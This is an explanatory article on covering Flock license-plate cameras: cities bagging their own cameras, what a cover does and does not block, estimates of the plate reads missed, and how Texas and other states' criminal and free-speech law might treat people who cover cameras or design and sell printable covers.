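Pflugerville, Texas, covered its 28 leased cameras in August 2026. Its contract had ended on July 31, but the cameras kept running while the city negotiated an extension. A resident then obtained the search records. They showed that 459 outside organizations had made nearly 1.6 million searches in six months, council member Jonathan Coffman said in FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas*. The city had authorized only 83 agencies, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*.

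City Manager James Hartshorn ordered staff to cover the cameras and turn off the system, Community Impact reports. The council then voted unanimously to end the agreement. Coffman said the city had set the software to block that kind of sharing and "it happened anyway". Covering the cameras had an advantage over changing a software setting because residents could see the covers.

No outlet is known to have reported that Flock removed the cameras in Dayton or Pflugerville, or what it told Pflugerville about removal.

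### How fast a city can do it

Cities can cover many cameras quickly. Excelsior Springs, Missouri, bagged all 15 of its cameras on October 20, 2026, one day after its council voted to end the contract (Schwentker, *‘I’m glad they are coming down’*, 2026). Columbus, Ohio, began covering 65 cameras the day after its mayor paused their use, though some were still uncovered that afternoon (WYSU, *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras*, 2026). These workers had trucks and their city's permission, and that permission also puts them in a different legal position from a protester.

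Instead of bagging cameras, some police departments have unplugged or removed them when Flock ignored their requests, according to *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* (Hughes, 2026). Monroe County, Indiana, agreed to spend $3,000 to remove six cameras, or $500 each, according to a list of cancellations kept by Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian group. Bagging is cheaper and avoids a dispute over equipment that Flock leases to its customers, but it leaves the cameras in place.

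### What a cover blocks and what it leaves running

A cover blocks the camera's view, so the software can't record plates or describe vehicles. The camera still has power and a connection to Flock's servers, so it can start recording again as soon as somebody removes the cover.

Covering a camera does not erase its earlier records, which are stored in Flock's cloud system and not in the camera, according to a ZDNET article excerpted by beSpacific. Police can therefore keep searching those records until Flock deletes them. Verona's police chief said Flock kept the city's data for 30 days, so a bag put up in mid-January would not have affected images from late December.

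The complaint in Pflugerville was about outside agencies searching existing records. Covering the cameras kept new plate reads out of the database, but the city needed to cut off access to stop searches of the records already there.

A cover may not even fully block the picture. After a Missouri town put trash bags over its cameras, *Flock Cameras Can Still Record License Plates Using Infrared* (Chemello, 2026) reported in November that bagged cameras can still record plates. Infrared is light that people cannot see, and plate readers commonly use it at night because plates reflect it well. Flock Safety's *LPR Cameras That Give Law Enforcement True City-Wide Coverage* (2019) describes one Flock camera as "not solely relying on infrared technology", which implies that it uses some infrared.

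If bags let through enough infrared for a camera to read plates, some cities that bagged their cameras have stopped fewer reads than they thought. The finding about bags does not show whether the Flock Sock works, because plastics differ in how much infrared they let through and nobody has checked whether a camera can see through the Sock.

### How soon does anyone notice?

Neither Flock nor any police department is known to have published figures on how quickly staff notice or clear a blocked camera. Diaz guessed that bagged cameras sent "garbage data" to Flock, and that the company finally agreed to remove Verona's cameras because it wanted to clean up its network.

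The timing in Verona fits his theory, but Evanston is a counterexample, since two cameras there stayed up for months after the city began covering them. In Verona, Flock may also have responded to the repeated requests or to the embarrassment of a mayor posting photographs of bagged cameras.

A police dashboard might show useless pictures from a blocked camera, as Diaz supposed, or nothing at all. Flock describes its cameras as motion-activated, so a camera that cannot detect passing cars through a cover may never take a picture. The thefts in Winona, Minnesota, which officers discovered only after the cameras had stopped sending data, show that police can notice when this happens but may take a while to do so.

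Someone may see the cover first, since a bag or plastic shell on a pole is visible to every officer and city worker who drives past. How long it stays on after that depends on whether anyone has the time and equipment to reach it.

The city covers lasted because the people who would normally have removed them had put them there, so they don't show how long a protester's cover would last. It might be an hour or a week. The forum skeptic only guessed that Flock would lose no more than a couple of hours of footage.

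### How many plate reads does a cover prevent?

Suppose that a cover stays on for six hours and blocks everything. Flock's national figures give a rough idea of how many reads the camera would miss:

- 20 billion reads a month ÷ 120,000 cameras = about 167,000 reads per camera per month
- 167,000 ÷ 30 days = about 5,600 reads per camera per day
- 5,600 × 6/24 = about 1,400 reads in six hours

Flock gave both inputs to The Washington Post in August 2026, according to Young Americans for Liberty. Axios got the same camera total from Flock, so its report does not independently confirm the number.

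DeFlock's volunteers had mapped about 110,000 Flock cameras by August 20, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*. Their count is a partly independent check on Flock's total, and the two are compatible because the map is probably incomplete.

The average can be checked against data from Oakland, California, where 293 plate readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. That is about 6,000 reads per reader per day.

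| Basis for the estimate | Reads per camera per day | Reads missed in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flock's reads and Flock's camera count | 5,600 | 1,400 |
| Flock's reads and DeFlock's camera count | 6,100 | 1,500 |
| Oakland's readers in 2025 | 6,000 | 1,500 |

The three results are close, although the first two rely on the same 20 billion reads and the third covers only Oakland. The estimate of 1,400 is therefore reasonable for an average camera over an average six hours.

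The number of reads a cover prevents depends on how busy the camera is. A camera on a highway may read many times more plates than one at the entrance to a housing development. If one camera reads 20,000 plates a day and another reads 500, a six-hour cover prevents about 5,000 reads at the first and 125 at the second. A few very busy cameras can pull up the average, so the typical camera probably reads fewer than the average of 5,600 plates a day.

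The calculation also treats every hour alike, although six hours that include the evening rush will usually contain far more traffic than six hours after midnight. It counts reads rather than people, so a commuter who drives past twice is counted twice.

### A small gap in a large network

Drivers who pass during those six hours do benefit, because police who later search that camera's records will find nothing for that period.

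The gap is small, though. Flock now keeps reads for seven days by default, so six hours is less than 4% of the time covered by one camera's records. The 1,400 missed reads are about one in every 480,000 that Flock collects across its network in a day. Protesters would need 260 six-hour covers on average cameras to prevent as many reads as Columbus could by covering its 65 cameras for one full day, assuming those cameras would otherwise have been recording.

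A cover also stops hotlist alerts at that spot, including alerts for missing people. Very few passing cars are on a hotlist, so most groups of 1,400 reads will probably contain few or no useful alerts. But one missed alert could matter a great deal, and police would have no way of knowing they had missed it.

How much a covered camera hinders the police depends partly on whether the next camera down the road catches the same car a few minutes later. Other cameras also limit the benefit to ordinary drivers. If one of the five cameras on a person's regular route is covered, the other four still read their plate on each trip.

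A city that covers every camera it controls still leaves others running. Columbus did not cover dozens of nearby cameras that belonged to Ohio State University, the state transportation department and other local governments. KEDT (2026) reports that Pflugerville's neighbor Round Rock kept its cameras, and that its police chief, Allen Banks, had no plans to stop using them unless the city council told him to or something changed.

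After Flock removed Verona's three cameras, roughly 25 others remained in the surrounding area, many along major highways. The county sheriff ran 24 cameras, and in March 2026 the county board announced a resolution to stop paying for them. Diaz told Sabino that if the sheriff's cameras were removed, nearby towns would have less reason to keep theirs, because each camera is more useful to police when they can search others too.

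## Is it a crime to put a cover on a Flock camera?

Covering a Flock camera is probably a crime in some states, even if the cover leaves no mark. SquidInk suggested that a removable cover would avoid "some of the troublesome labels" that come with wrecking a camera. That is partly right, because property crimes usually get more serious as the repair bill grows. But some states, most clearly Texas, also punish tampering that does no damage. One Texas defense lawyer thinks that merely blocking a lens could be a felony there. No one is known to have been arrested only for covering a camera, so the best guides are the statutes and the cases of people who did more than that.

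### Tampering without damage in Texas

Texas has no criminal law specifically against covering a plate reader. The most likely charge is criminal mischief, under section 28.03 of the Texas *Penal Code*. It applies to anyone who, without the owner's consent, deliberately damages or marks property, or deliberately tampers with it and causes the owner or a third person financial loss or "substantial inconvenience".

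A Sock that comes off cleanly would avoid the rules on damage and markings, but the rule on tampering is harder to avoid. Section 28.03 does not define tampering. A nearby section defines it as to "move, alter, or interfere with" railroad property. Blocking a lens would fit that wording, but the definition applies only to railroads. A defense lawyer could argue that a plastic shell resting on a camera does not alter the camera. The prosecutor would reply that the shell's purpose is to stop the camera from working, and most jurors would probably agree that this is tampering.

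The prosecutor must also prove a loss or a substantial inconvenience. If a passing city worker lifts the cover off in a minute, there may be neither. But a special trip with a truck costs wages and fuel, and police could argue that missing an alert about a wanted car is a substantial inconvenience. Section 28.03 does not define "substantial".

A cover could also accidentally damage the camera's housing if the plastic softened in the sun, as SquidInk warned it might. The person who put it there could then be charged with reckless damage, a low-level misdemeanor in Texas. Anyone who had read the warning would find it harder to deny being reckless.

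### The Texas penalties

The grade of criminal mischief depends mainly on the owner's loss. Chapter 12 of the Penal Code sets the maximum sentence for each grade.

| Owner's loss | Grade | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100, or substantial inconvenience only | Class C misdemeanor | $500 fine, no jail |
| $100 to under $750 | Class B misdemeanor | 180 days in jail |
| $750 to under $2,500 | Class A misdemeanor | 1 year in jail |
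| $2,500 to under $30,000 | State jail felony | 2 years |
| $30,000 to under $150,000 | Third-degree felony | 10 years |
| $150,000 to under $300,000 | Second-degree felony | 20 years |
| $300,000 or more | First-degree felony | Life |

Suppose a worker removes a cover in one trip and the camera is unharmed. If the trip costs $80, the offense is a Class C misdemeanor, punishable by at most a fine. If a contractor bills $150, the offense is Class B and could bring jail time. Monroe County, Indiana, agreed to pay $500 per camera to have its cameras taken down. Removing a cover should cost less than that, and even at $500 the offense would be Class B.

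If the camera is ruined, the owner has to replace it. Police in Oviedo, Florida, and Faribault, Minnesota, put the price of a new one at about $800, and a loss of that size is Class A. That is only about $50 above the $750 threshold, so the method of valuation matters. Texas values destroyed property at its fair market value, and a used camera might be worth less than $750. The state uses the replacement cost only if nobody can establish a market value. That could easily happen here, since Flock leases its cameras and there may be no ordinary market for used ones.

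Vandalizing a single $800 camera in Texas usually isn't a felony, although Langley told Anderson that people who vandalize cameras are "committing a felony". It would be one if installation and other costs added another $1,700. They could add that much because prosecutors can include labor, traffic control and system testing in their estimates, according to Reaves Legal, the website of Texas defense lawyer Walter Reaves.

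Repeated acts can also add up to a felony. Texas allows prosecutors to combine the losses when someone tampers with several items as part of one scheme. If each cover cost $80 to remove, ten covers would bring the loss to $800, a Class A misdemeanor, and 32 would bring it to $2,560, a state jail felony. A single $80 loss would bring only a fine.

A prosecutor could charge someone with a Class A misdemeanor even if the cover did no damage. The code explains how to measure the loss when property is destroyed or damaged, but not when someone has only tampered with it. If a court cannot work out the loss under those rules, the law treats it as more than $750 and less than $2,500, which could support the Class A charge. The defense would have a good argument that the cost of a service visit is easy to work out. It could also argue that the legislature made causing inconvenience without a loss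 a Class C offense.

Two other provisions could turn a small loss into a felony:

- **Public services.** Interrupting a "public service" is a state jail felony even if the loss is small. Police cameras sound like a public service, but the code limits the term to services that state utility and environmental regulators oversee, or that a government has "enfranchised". A city's lease of some cameras probably does not qualify.
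- **Traffic signals.** Tampering with a traffic-control device, or with "any item attached" to one, is a third-degree felony if the loss is under $150,000. Read literally, this would include a Flock camera mounted on a traffic signal. The code's examples of attached items are all metal wiring, so legislators were probably thinking of thieves who steal it for scrap.

No charge over a Flock camera is known to have relied on either provision.

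### Could blocking a lens be a computer crime?

Reaves argues that a person who unplugged a camera, painted over it or "otherwise blocked it" could be guilty of a computer crime. He calls this a third-degree felony "regardless of the circumstances". If he is right, someone who might otherwise be fined $500 for covering a camera could face up to ten years in prison.

Reaves cites the wrong section of the Texas *Penal Code*. He names section 33.02, which punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission, with penalties that vary. The wording he describes is in section 33.022, "electronic access interference", which makes it a third-degree felony to intentionally interrupt or suspend "access to a computer system or computer network" without the owner's consent, even if it causes no financial loss.

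His reading is possible. The code defines a computer broadly enough to include a camera with a processor, along with any input equipment connected to it. Its definition of access includes storing data in a computer, retrieving data from it and using any of its resources. A prosecutor could argue that a covered camera is a resource that police can no longer use.

A narrower reading is more convincing, because a cover blocks light rather than access to the camera or its stored plate reads. The phrase "interruption of computer services", which appears elsewhere in the same chapter, would fit a blocked camera better, but legislators did not use it in section 33.022.

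The history of the offense also favors the narrower reading. It began in a 2017 bill, Capriglione's *Texas Cybercrime Act*. The final law exempts network and online service providers that interrupt access for a legitimate business purpose, and it created an offense for ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. This suggests that legislators were thinking of attacks over a network, not plastic covers. Reaves' reading would also make it a felony to hold a sign in front of a lens, since section 33.022 does not require touching anything.

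Reaves does not name any court that has accepted his view. He writes that the only arrest he had seen was for this offense, but he does not give a name or place or say whether the person blocked a camera or unplugged it. An arrest would not settle the question, because a judge could still reject the charge.

### Florida, Arizona, Minnesota and Louisiana

SquidInk's claim is stronger in Florida. Section 806.13 of the Florida Statutes defines criminal mischief as willfully and maliciously damaging someone else's property, and a cover that does no damage does not fit that definition well.

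In Florida, damaging a camera becomes a felony when the damage reaches $1,000. News 6's *Oviedo arrest over decoy Flock camera raises questions about surveillance* (2026) describes an arrest report that lists the price of a real camera as about $800 plus installation, so replacing one could reach that threshold. In Destin, deputies arrested a man for felony criminal mischief over a damaged camera, according to Get The Coast's *Man arrested after Flock camera damaged in Destin*. The sheriff's office had already deactivated all its Flock cameras, but it warned that destroying them was still a crime.

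In the Florida case most like the use of a Sock, investigators accuse Christopher Iglesias, 43, of using a long pole to spray-paint camera lenses about 12 feet above the ground in two counties around Orlando (Winn, 2026, *Orlando man accused of spray-painting Flock cameras across 2 counties*). The method resembles lifting a Sock into place, but paint sticks to the lens, and somebody has to clean or replace it. The repair may not cost much. After three incidents in St. Petersburg, a police spokesman told WUSF (2026) that "what we will likely do is just remove the paint".

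Arizona law is worse for someone who covers a camera. Its criminal damage statute, section 13-1602, includes recklessly tampering with property so as to substantially impair its function. A cover that blocks a camera's view of the road stops its main function until someone removes it, though the defense could argue that such a brief interruption is not substantial. As in Florida, the offense can become a felony at $1,000 in damage, and the grade rises with the amount. Arizona counts labor as well as parts. Phoenix police arrested a man on a class 4 felony charge after he allegedly did more than $47,000 of damage to a speed camera, Phoenix New Times reports.

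Minnesota's property damage law, section 609.595, requires actual damage, so using a cover that leaves the camera unharmed might not violate it. But prosecutors there have used another law against a man who took a camera.

The law is clearer in Louisiana, where the statute on crime cameras names license plate readers. Moritz reports in *Is it Illegal to Interfere With Flock Cameras?* that tampering with one can bring up to two years in jail and a $2,000 fine. She also writes that most states have laws against interfering with surveillance cameras, but she describes only Louisiana's.

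### The camera that looked at the sky

The Apache Junction case in Arizona comes closest to testing SquidInk's claim, because Ed Kahle says he left the camera itself unharmed. On August 8, 2026, Kahle noticed a Flock camera at the corner of Superstition Boulevard and Goldfield Road while driving to lunch, and he backed his work truck into the pole until it bent. He told FOX 10 Phoenix that he saw the camera "looking at the sky" and decided that was "good enough" (*Arizona man uses truck to bend flock camera in Apache Junction*).

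Police arrested him that night and kept his truck. He faces a felony charge of criminal damage "because of the cost of the camera", according to FOX 10 Phoenix, which gives no figure. At $800, the camera alone would not reach Arizona's $1,000 felony threshold, so prosecutors may be counting the pole and labor or using a higher price. Somebody has since removed the camera, and Kahle fears the charge is a felony because the camera no longer works.

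Kahle says he understands that what he did was illegal but does not regret it. That week, the Pinal County sheriff, Ross Teeple, announced that he would not renew the county's contract for the cameras, citing government overreach and constitutional privacy. Two days after Kahle's arrest, an Apache Junction police officer resigned because an internal investigation had found that he used plate readers to track his wife, FOX 4 reports. Neither event is a legal defense for bending a pole. Kahle was still waiting for a court date when FOX 10 Phoenix reported on his case.

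Kahle was arrested on a felony charge even though he left the lens intact. But he bent a steel pole with a truck, which a court would readily consider damage. Prosecutors could claim much lower repair costs for a cover that a worker can lift off.

### The emergency communications charge in Faribault

In Faribault, Minnesota, Justin Lee Campbell faces three charges over a camera that prosecutors say he stole. According to the criminal complaint described in FOX 9's *Faribault man charged with stealing Flock camera he claimed tracked him*, Campbell told people at a shop that Flock cameras were tracking him in and out of the city, and around midnight on July 26, 2026, he talked there about wanting to take one.

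The camera went offline at 1:43 a.m. on July 27, and police found its cables cut. Campbell allegedly brought it into the same shop that afternoon, bragged about taking it and tried to pull it apart. He told police he had found it in the road and did not know what it was. Officers found the camera in his garage with tape over its lens.

Prosecutors charged Campbell with theft, fourth-degree property damage and interfering with emergency communications. The interference charge is a felony and the theft charge is a gross misdemeanor, according to *Law enforcement agencies report widespread ALPR vandalism* (Walsh, 2026). Police valued the camera at $800 and the cables at $50, but the felony charge is not based on the value of the equipment. In its story on the charges, FOX 9 reported that the cameras send alerts to officers and dispatchers, including Amber Alerts for abducted children. Those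 alerts are probably the basis for the interference charge. A judge released Campbell without bail and a hearing is set for October 7.

A prosecutor could try the same charge against somebody who covers a camera, since a blocked camera cannot produce alerts either. The charge would be harder to prove because the camera would still be connected and able to communicate. The complaint also does not treat the tape as a separate offense, and taping over the lens of an already disconnected camera blocks no police alerts.

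### Has anyone been arrested for a cover alone?

No arrest solely for covering a Flock camera has come to light. FOX 4's list of incidents up to mid-August includes nobody accused only of that. A subheading on Walsh's article mentions arrests in Minnesota, Florida and California of people who "damaged, blocked or stole" plate readers. The article itself reports arrests in Minnesota and California. The only person it describes blocking a camera is a Florida protester with a sign, and it does not report that police arrested him.

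In April 2025, somebody started turning Flock cameras in Suffolk, Virginia, toward the woods, which, like a cover, made them useless without necessarily breaking them. Cameras later began to disappear, and some ended up on an interstate highway. Police accuse Jeffrey Sovern, an Air Force engineer, of disabling 13 in all, according to Jalopnik's *Air Force Engineer Took Down 13 Flock Cameras*. Because the case also involves the later removals, it is a poor guide to how police would have treated the turned cameras alone.

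The lack of arrests does not show that covers are legal, because few people may have used them and an officer who finds one may simply take it down.

### Blocking the view without touching the camera

Carl Gunn, a 77-year-old from St. Petersburg, Florida, blocks cameras without touching them. He became interested in the cameras after finding one that somebody had cut down. He used a broomstick to lengthen his swimming pool pole, attached a sign reading "Down with the Flock" and began holding it in front of lenses from a lawn chair. He told WUSF's *'Don't be following me'* (2026) that he chooses cameras he can reach without blocking a sidewalk, preferably with some shade.

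During one protest, two police cars arrived. A passerby filmed the encounter and offered to bail Gunn out, and the video's caption claimed police had arrested him. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Footage Shows Man Blocking Flock Camera With Comically Gigantic Protest Sign*, found no case under Gunn's name in county court records. On August 3, the St. Petersburg police confirmed that his protest was legal, according to News 6's *Down with the Flock* (2026).

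Brady O'Rourke does much the same with his roof rake in Crystal, Minnesota. He holds up his sign for 20 or 30 minutes at a time and waves to drivers, some of whom honk in support. Anderson, who watched him, mentions no police response.

Both men have a strong free-speech argument. They stand in public view with a political message for passing drivers, and political speech is among the things American courts protect most firmly. They also leave the camera as they found it, so it is hard to accuse them of damage or even tampering.

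The argument against people who hold signs in front of police cameras is that blocking a camera is an act as well as a message, since they could show the same sign a few feet to one side without blocking anything. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. It reasoned that the government had an important interest, unrelated to his message, in protecting the cards. A city could make a similar claim about its cameras.

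But the city would first need a law that forbids what the sign-holders do. Reaves and Moritz both list forms of obstruction among the possible charges for interfering with cameras, but neither cites a case against somebody with a sign. Obstruction laws usually cover getting in the way of an officer, not a camera. The St. Petersburg police evidently saw no offense. Their opinion does not bind prosecutors in other states, but it is the only known official view of a protest that did nothing but block a camera.

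A person who uses a Flock Sock has a weaker free-speech argument because the Sock touches the camera, stays there after the person leaves and carries no message a driver could read.

### Consent, ownership and intent

Whether covering a camera is legal can depend on consent. 404 Media reported that Dayton and Evanston put bags over cameras in their own cities, but a protester who did the same would not have permission. Go Flock Yourself's disclaimer about permission is therefore better legal guidance than SquidInk's promise of no damage.

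It isn't always obvious who can give permission. A Flock camera may belong to a city, a business, a homeowners association or Flock itself, Reaves notes. Ownership can also affect the charge. Illinois prosecutors filed felony charges that apply specifically to government property against three men accused of taking and vandalizing cameras, according to FOX 4.

For computer crimes, Texas defines an owner as anyone who has title to the property, has possession of it, "whether lawful or not", or has a greater right to possess it than the accused. The state's general definition is much the same. So both Flock and a city that leases its cameras can count as owners. Even if Flock left a camera up after its contract ended, a protester would not gain a right to cover it.

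Some opponents feel that the cameras are partly theirs. "My tax dollars are funding cameras at the end of my block," O'Rourke told Anderson. Paying taxes does not make a resident the legal owner of city equipment. In Texas, even a real share would not be a defense if somebody else also had an interest in the camera; it would only reduce the loss. If a member of a homeowners association could prove a 1% share in a ruined $800 camera, the loss would fall to $792, and the offense would still be a Class A misdemeanor.

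Claiming good intentions would not help either. The Texas tampering rule requires a person to act intentionally or knowingly, but it does not require malice. Somebody who uses a pole to slide a shell over a lens plainly means to do so, and SquidInk's story about protecting the camera from sunburn would not change that. Reaves warns that prosecutors can use a person's online posts, including jokes, as evidence of intent. Prosecutors would still have to prove who put the cover there, that the owner had not agreed to it, and that it caused the loss they claim.

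In Florida, where the law requires malice, a harmless motive might matter more, but a jury would have to believe that the person covered the camera to protect it.

### Is an unconstitutional camera fair game?

Many opponents would defend a cover by arguing that the camera itself is illegal. Gunn says the cameras violate his Fourth Amendment rights, and Sovern reportedly believes the same. Flock disagrees, telling WUSF that more than 40 courts have found that plate readers "cannot track the whole of an individual's movements". Moritz also writes that courts have generally upheld the cameras, though she considers the law less clear when police track someone for a long period without a warrant.

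The opponents' argument became stronger when the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police had obtained a suspect's location data through a warrant to search millions of accounts for anyone who had been near a crime scene. According to Peikoff (2026) in *A can of spray paint is not an argument*, the Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment and rejected the government's argument that taking only a small part of the data made a difference. Peikoff thinks the ruling will help people who challenge Flock in court, because police can no longer easily defend collecting everything by saying they look at only a little of it.

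Peikoff writes for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that defends property rights and is looking for people willing to bring such cases. So she is as sympathetic to the constitutional argument as almost any lawyer, but she rejects it as an excuse for damage. She writes that breaking a camera "answers a claimed rights violation with an established one". She calls Gunn's protest "peaceful, legal, and clever".

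A Sock falls between those examples, since it interferes with the camera but is meant not to break it. The constitutional defense would still be weak. Someone whose rights the police violate can sue or ask a judge to throw out evidence, but does not normally gain a right to interfere with police equipment. Reaves writes that this is usually true even if a court later finds the surveillance unconstitutional.

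A necessity defense is also unlikely to help. It generally excuses a crime only when the person had to act at once to prevent a greater harm and had no reasonable legal alternative. A prosecutor could cite the cities that have dropped their cameras after residents complained as evidence that complaining was a reasonable legal alternative.

Peikoff's own theory also works against someone who covers a lens. She argues that a camera may lawfully record what an officer on the same road could see, and that the violation comes from keeping everybody's location records for long periods. On that view, a cover blocks legal recording and doesn't affect the stored records.

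## Is it legal to design, share or sell such a cover?

Designing a camera cover and sharing the file is probably legal in most of the United States. No prosecutor is known to have charged a designer or website over one, and nobody is known to have sued. Printing or selling covers is riskier. In Texas, making a tool for a crime can be a felony even when the crime itself would bring only a fine.

Jalopnik pointed out that SquidInk had only created a printer file and wrote that "we don't think that's a crime", while admitting that its staff are not lawyers. That is a reasonable guess about the file, but it doesn't apply to people who print the covers or sell them.

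### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Putting a cover on a camera interferes with another person's property. A person can design, print or sell a cover without touching a camera, so a prosecutor would have to charge them under a different law and, in most cases, prove that they meant to help commit a crime.

No state is known to have banned files for camera covers. Legislators can write such laws, though. In 2018, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, New Jersey made it a crime to give files for printing guns to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. Without a similar law on covers, prosecutors would have to rely on general criminal law. In Texas, the likeliest charges are these:

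| Act | Likeliest charge | What the prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the model | None, for someone working alone | Not applicable |
| Posting the file | Being a party to a user's offense | Somebody used the cover illegally, and the designer meant to help |
| Printing a cover | Making a criminal instrument | The cover is specially designed for an offense, and the maker intended it for one |
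| Selling finished covers | Selling a criminal instrument | The cover is specially designed for an offense, and the seller meant to help a buyer commit one |

Designing the cover is legally the safest of the four acts. Texas law requires "more than mere preparation" for a criminal attempt, and creating a design is preparation at most.

### Aiding, conspiracy and solicitation in Texas

A designer who posts a file could be responsible for what a user does with it. Under Texas law, a person is a party to someone else's offense if they encourage or aid it with "intent to promote or assist" it, so a designer is not a party just because they expect some people to misuse the file.

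Liability for assisting an offense also requires that someone committed it. Nobody has confirmed that anyone put a Flock Sock on a camera, so the public evidence is not enough to start such a case against SquidInk. If a Sock were found on a camera, prosecutors would not have to convict the user first, but they would still have to prove that the user committed an offense, which is difficult if nobody knows who the user was.

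The designer would face the same grade of offense as the user. If the cover is cheap to remove, that means only a fine. A prosecutor might try to reach a felony by adding up the losses from many users, but Texas requires those losses to come from a single scheme, and strangers who download the same file and act on their own don't obviously share one.

Reaves Legal warns that people who go beyond advocacy could face charges of conspiracy or solicitation. Conspiracy in Texas requires an agreement to commit a felony and a step toward carrying it out. Downloading a file is not an agreement, and covering one camera is usually a misdemeanor at worst. But a group that agreed to cover dozens of cameras could be planning a state jail felony, because the removal costs would add up. If one member printed the covers, that could count as the step. The conspiracy charge would be one grade lower than the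 planned felony, which would make it a Class A misdemeanor.

Reaves's claim that blocking a lens is a computer crime is doubtful. If it were correct, two people who agreed to cover even one camera could face a state jail felony charge for conspiracy.

A solicitation charge is much less likely. Texas's general solicitation law applies only to people who try to get someone else to commit a capital or first-degree felony. Criminal mischief would reach that level only if someone ruined about 375 cameras at $800 each.

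### Is a printed cover a "criminal instrument"?

The most serious risk for people who print or sell covers comes from Texas's law on criminal instruments. *Tex. Penal Code Section 16.01*, reproduced by Public.Law, defines a criminal instrument as anything "specially designed, made, or adapted for use in the commission of an offense". Making or selling one with the intent to use it in an offense, or to help someone else do so, is a state jail felony, punishable by up to two years in jail.

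The grade does not depend on how serious the intended offense is, so somebody who printed a Sock at home and put it on a camera could in theory face two years for the printing and a $500 fine for the covering. Possessing a criminal instrument is a lesser offense, one category below the intended crime, but there is no category below a Class C misdemeanor.

Texas courts have disagreed about which objects count as specially designed for crime. Larsen (2003) reviewed the earlier cases in *Danzi, Joshua Van v. State*, the appeal of a man convicted of possessing a slim jim, a strip of metal that opens locked cars. Police had found it in his trunk beside stolen property. The court accepted that the circumstances were suspicious but acquitted him of that charge because nothing showed that the tool was specially designed for crime.

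The cases offer three tests, and the Sock does differently under each:

- **Only criminal uses.** A federal court held in 1975 that the law applies to property that "can be used only for the commission of crime", and the state's highest criminal court endorsed that view a year later. The Sock would probably fall outside this test, because a city could use one on a camera it had decided to shut off, as several have done with bags.
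- **Primary purpose.** A state appeals court held in 1987 that crime need only be the object's main purpose. This is worse for the Sock, since SquidInk plainly did not design it for city workers.
- **Design and intended use together.** Another appeals court ruled in 1999 that judges should also consider what the owner meant to do with the object. This is the best test for a prosecutor, but Larsen rejected it because intent is a separate part of the offense.

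A defense lawyer could use SquidInk's claim that the Sock does no damage to argue that SquidInk designed it to avoid committing an offense. The prosecutor would point to the cost of removing it.

Larsen describes a 1991 case in which an appeals court threw out charges under this law against abortion protesters who had chained themselves together with bicycle locks. The court reasoned that an ordinary object does not become a criminal instrument because of how someone uses it. That reasoning would protect a person who buys garbage bags, but it is less help to someone who prints an object shaped to fit one company's camera.

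Section 16.01 fits SquidInk's posting of the file less well. The law applies to someone who "manufactures, adapts, sells, installs, or sets up" the instrument, and giving away a file is none of these. New Jersey's gun law, by contrast, expressly covers publishing or sharing a file, whether or not the person makes money from it.

MakerWorld says that all its models are free, but it lets designers sell commercial licenses, which allow other people to sell the printed objects. The $20.99 in Jalopnik's article could have been the price of such a license. If so, SquidInk was charging others for permission to sell the covers rather than selling them itself. That would make it harder to present the file as just a joke.

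### Incitement and instruction manuals

If prosecutors found a law that applied, the designer could still argue that the First Amendment protects the listing. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish speech that urges people to break the law only if the speaker intends to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court held that urging illegal action at some indefinite future time does not meet that standard.

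SquidInk's listing is not incitement under this rule because a reader has to download the file, print it and find a camera, which leaves plenty of time to reconsider. The GFY listing is even further from incitement because its designer tells people to use the tool only where they have permission.

A prosecutor would have more success arguing that the designer gave practical help. The leading case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), about *Hit Man*, a book that taught readers how to become contract killers. A man who followed its instructions murdered three people in Maryland, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding him. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, the publisher conceded that it had intended to help criminals. A federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not block the lawsuit, and the publisher later settled.

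SquidInk has made no such concession. But the court also thought a jury could infer the publisher's intent from the book's detailed instructions, its marketing and its lack of any other real use. A city could make a similar argument about the Sock, which fits a Flock camera and comes with a bracket for a broomstick. The argument would be weaker against GFY, which a homeowner could use on their own camera.

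*Rice* was a civil case about murder, and no court is known to have applied it to anything as minor as a plastic cover. A city that sued a designer and won might recover little more than the cost of sending a truck to remove the cover.

### Is a printable file speech?

The text of SquidInk's listing is clearly speech. Courts disagree about whether the file that tells a printer what to make is speech too.

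The first important case involved Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption software without a government license. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

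The latest ruling gives code less protection. In February 2026, Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for printing guns, lost its challenge to New Jersey's 2018 law. Krause (2026), writing for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code" and rejected the comparison with music. Krause reasoned that an act does not become speech just because it teaches someone how to do it, and gave bank robbery as an example.

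Under this ruling, judges must look at the kind of code, who uses it and how, what it is for, and what it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked those details, even after a lower court gave it a chance to add them. Krause therefore did not decide whether design files for 3D printers are speech.

A court would probably have more reason to treat SquidInk's file as speech. A printable model is mainly instructions for a machine, which weakens the argument, but this one comes with a political joke, and some people may have downloaded it for the joke alone. Even if a court accepted that the file was speech, the government could still regulate what the file does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated code that unlocked DVDs as speech but still upheld a ban on posting it.

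Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the February ruling as a partial gain for technology companies because the court agreed that some code is protected. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Defense Distributed's lawyers Blackman and Flores asked the Supreme Court in August to settle the conflict with *Junger*. They argue that courts should treat code that communicates as speech and consider what it does only when deciding how far the government may restrict it. The Supreme Court is not known to have ruled on the petition. Neither *Junger* nor the New Jersey ruling binds courts in Texas.

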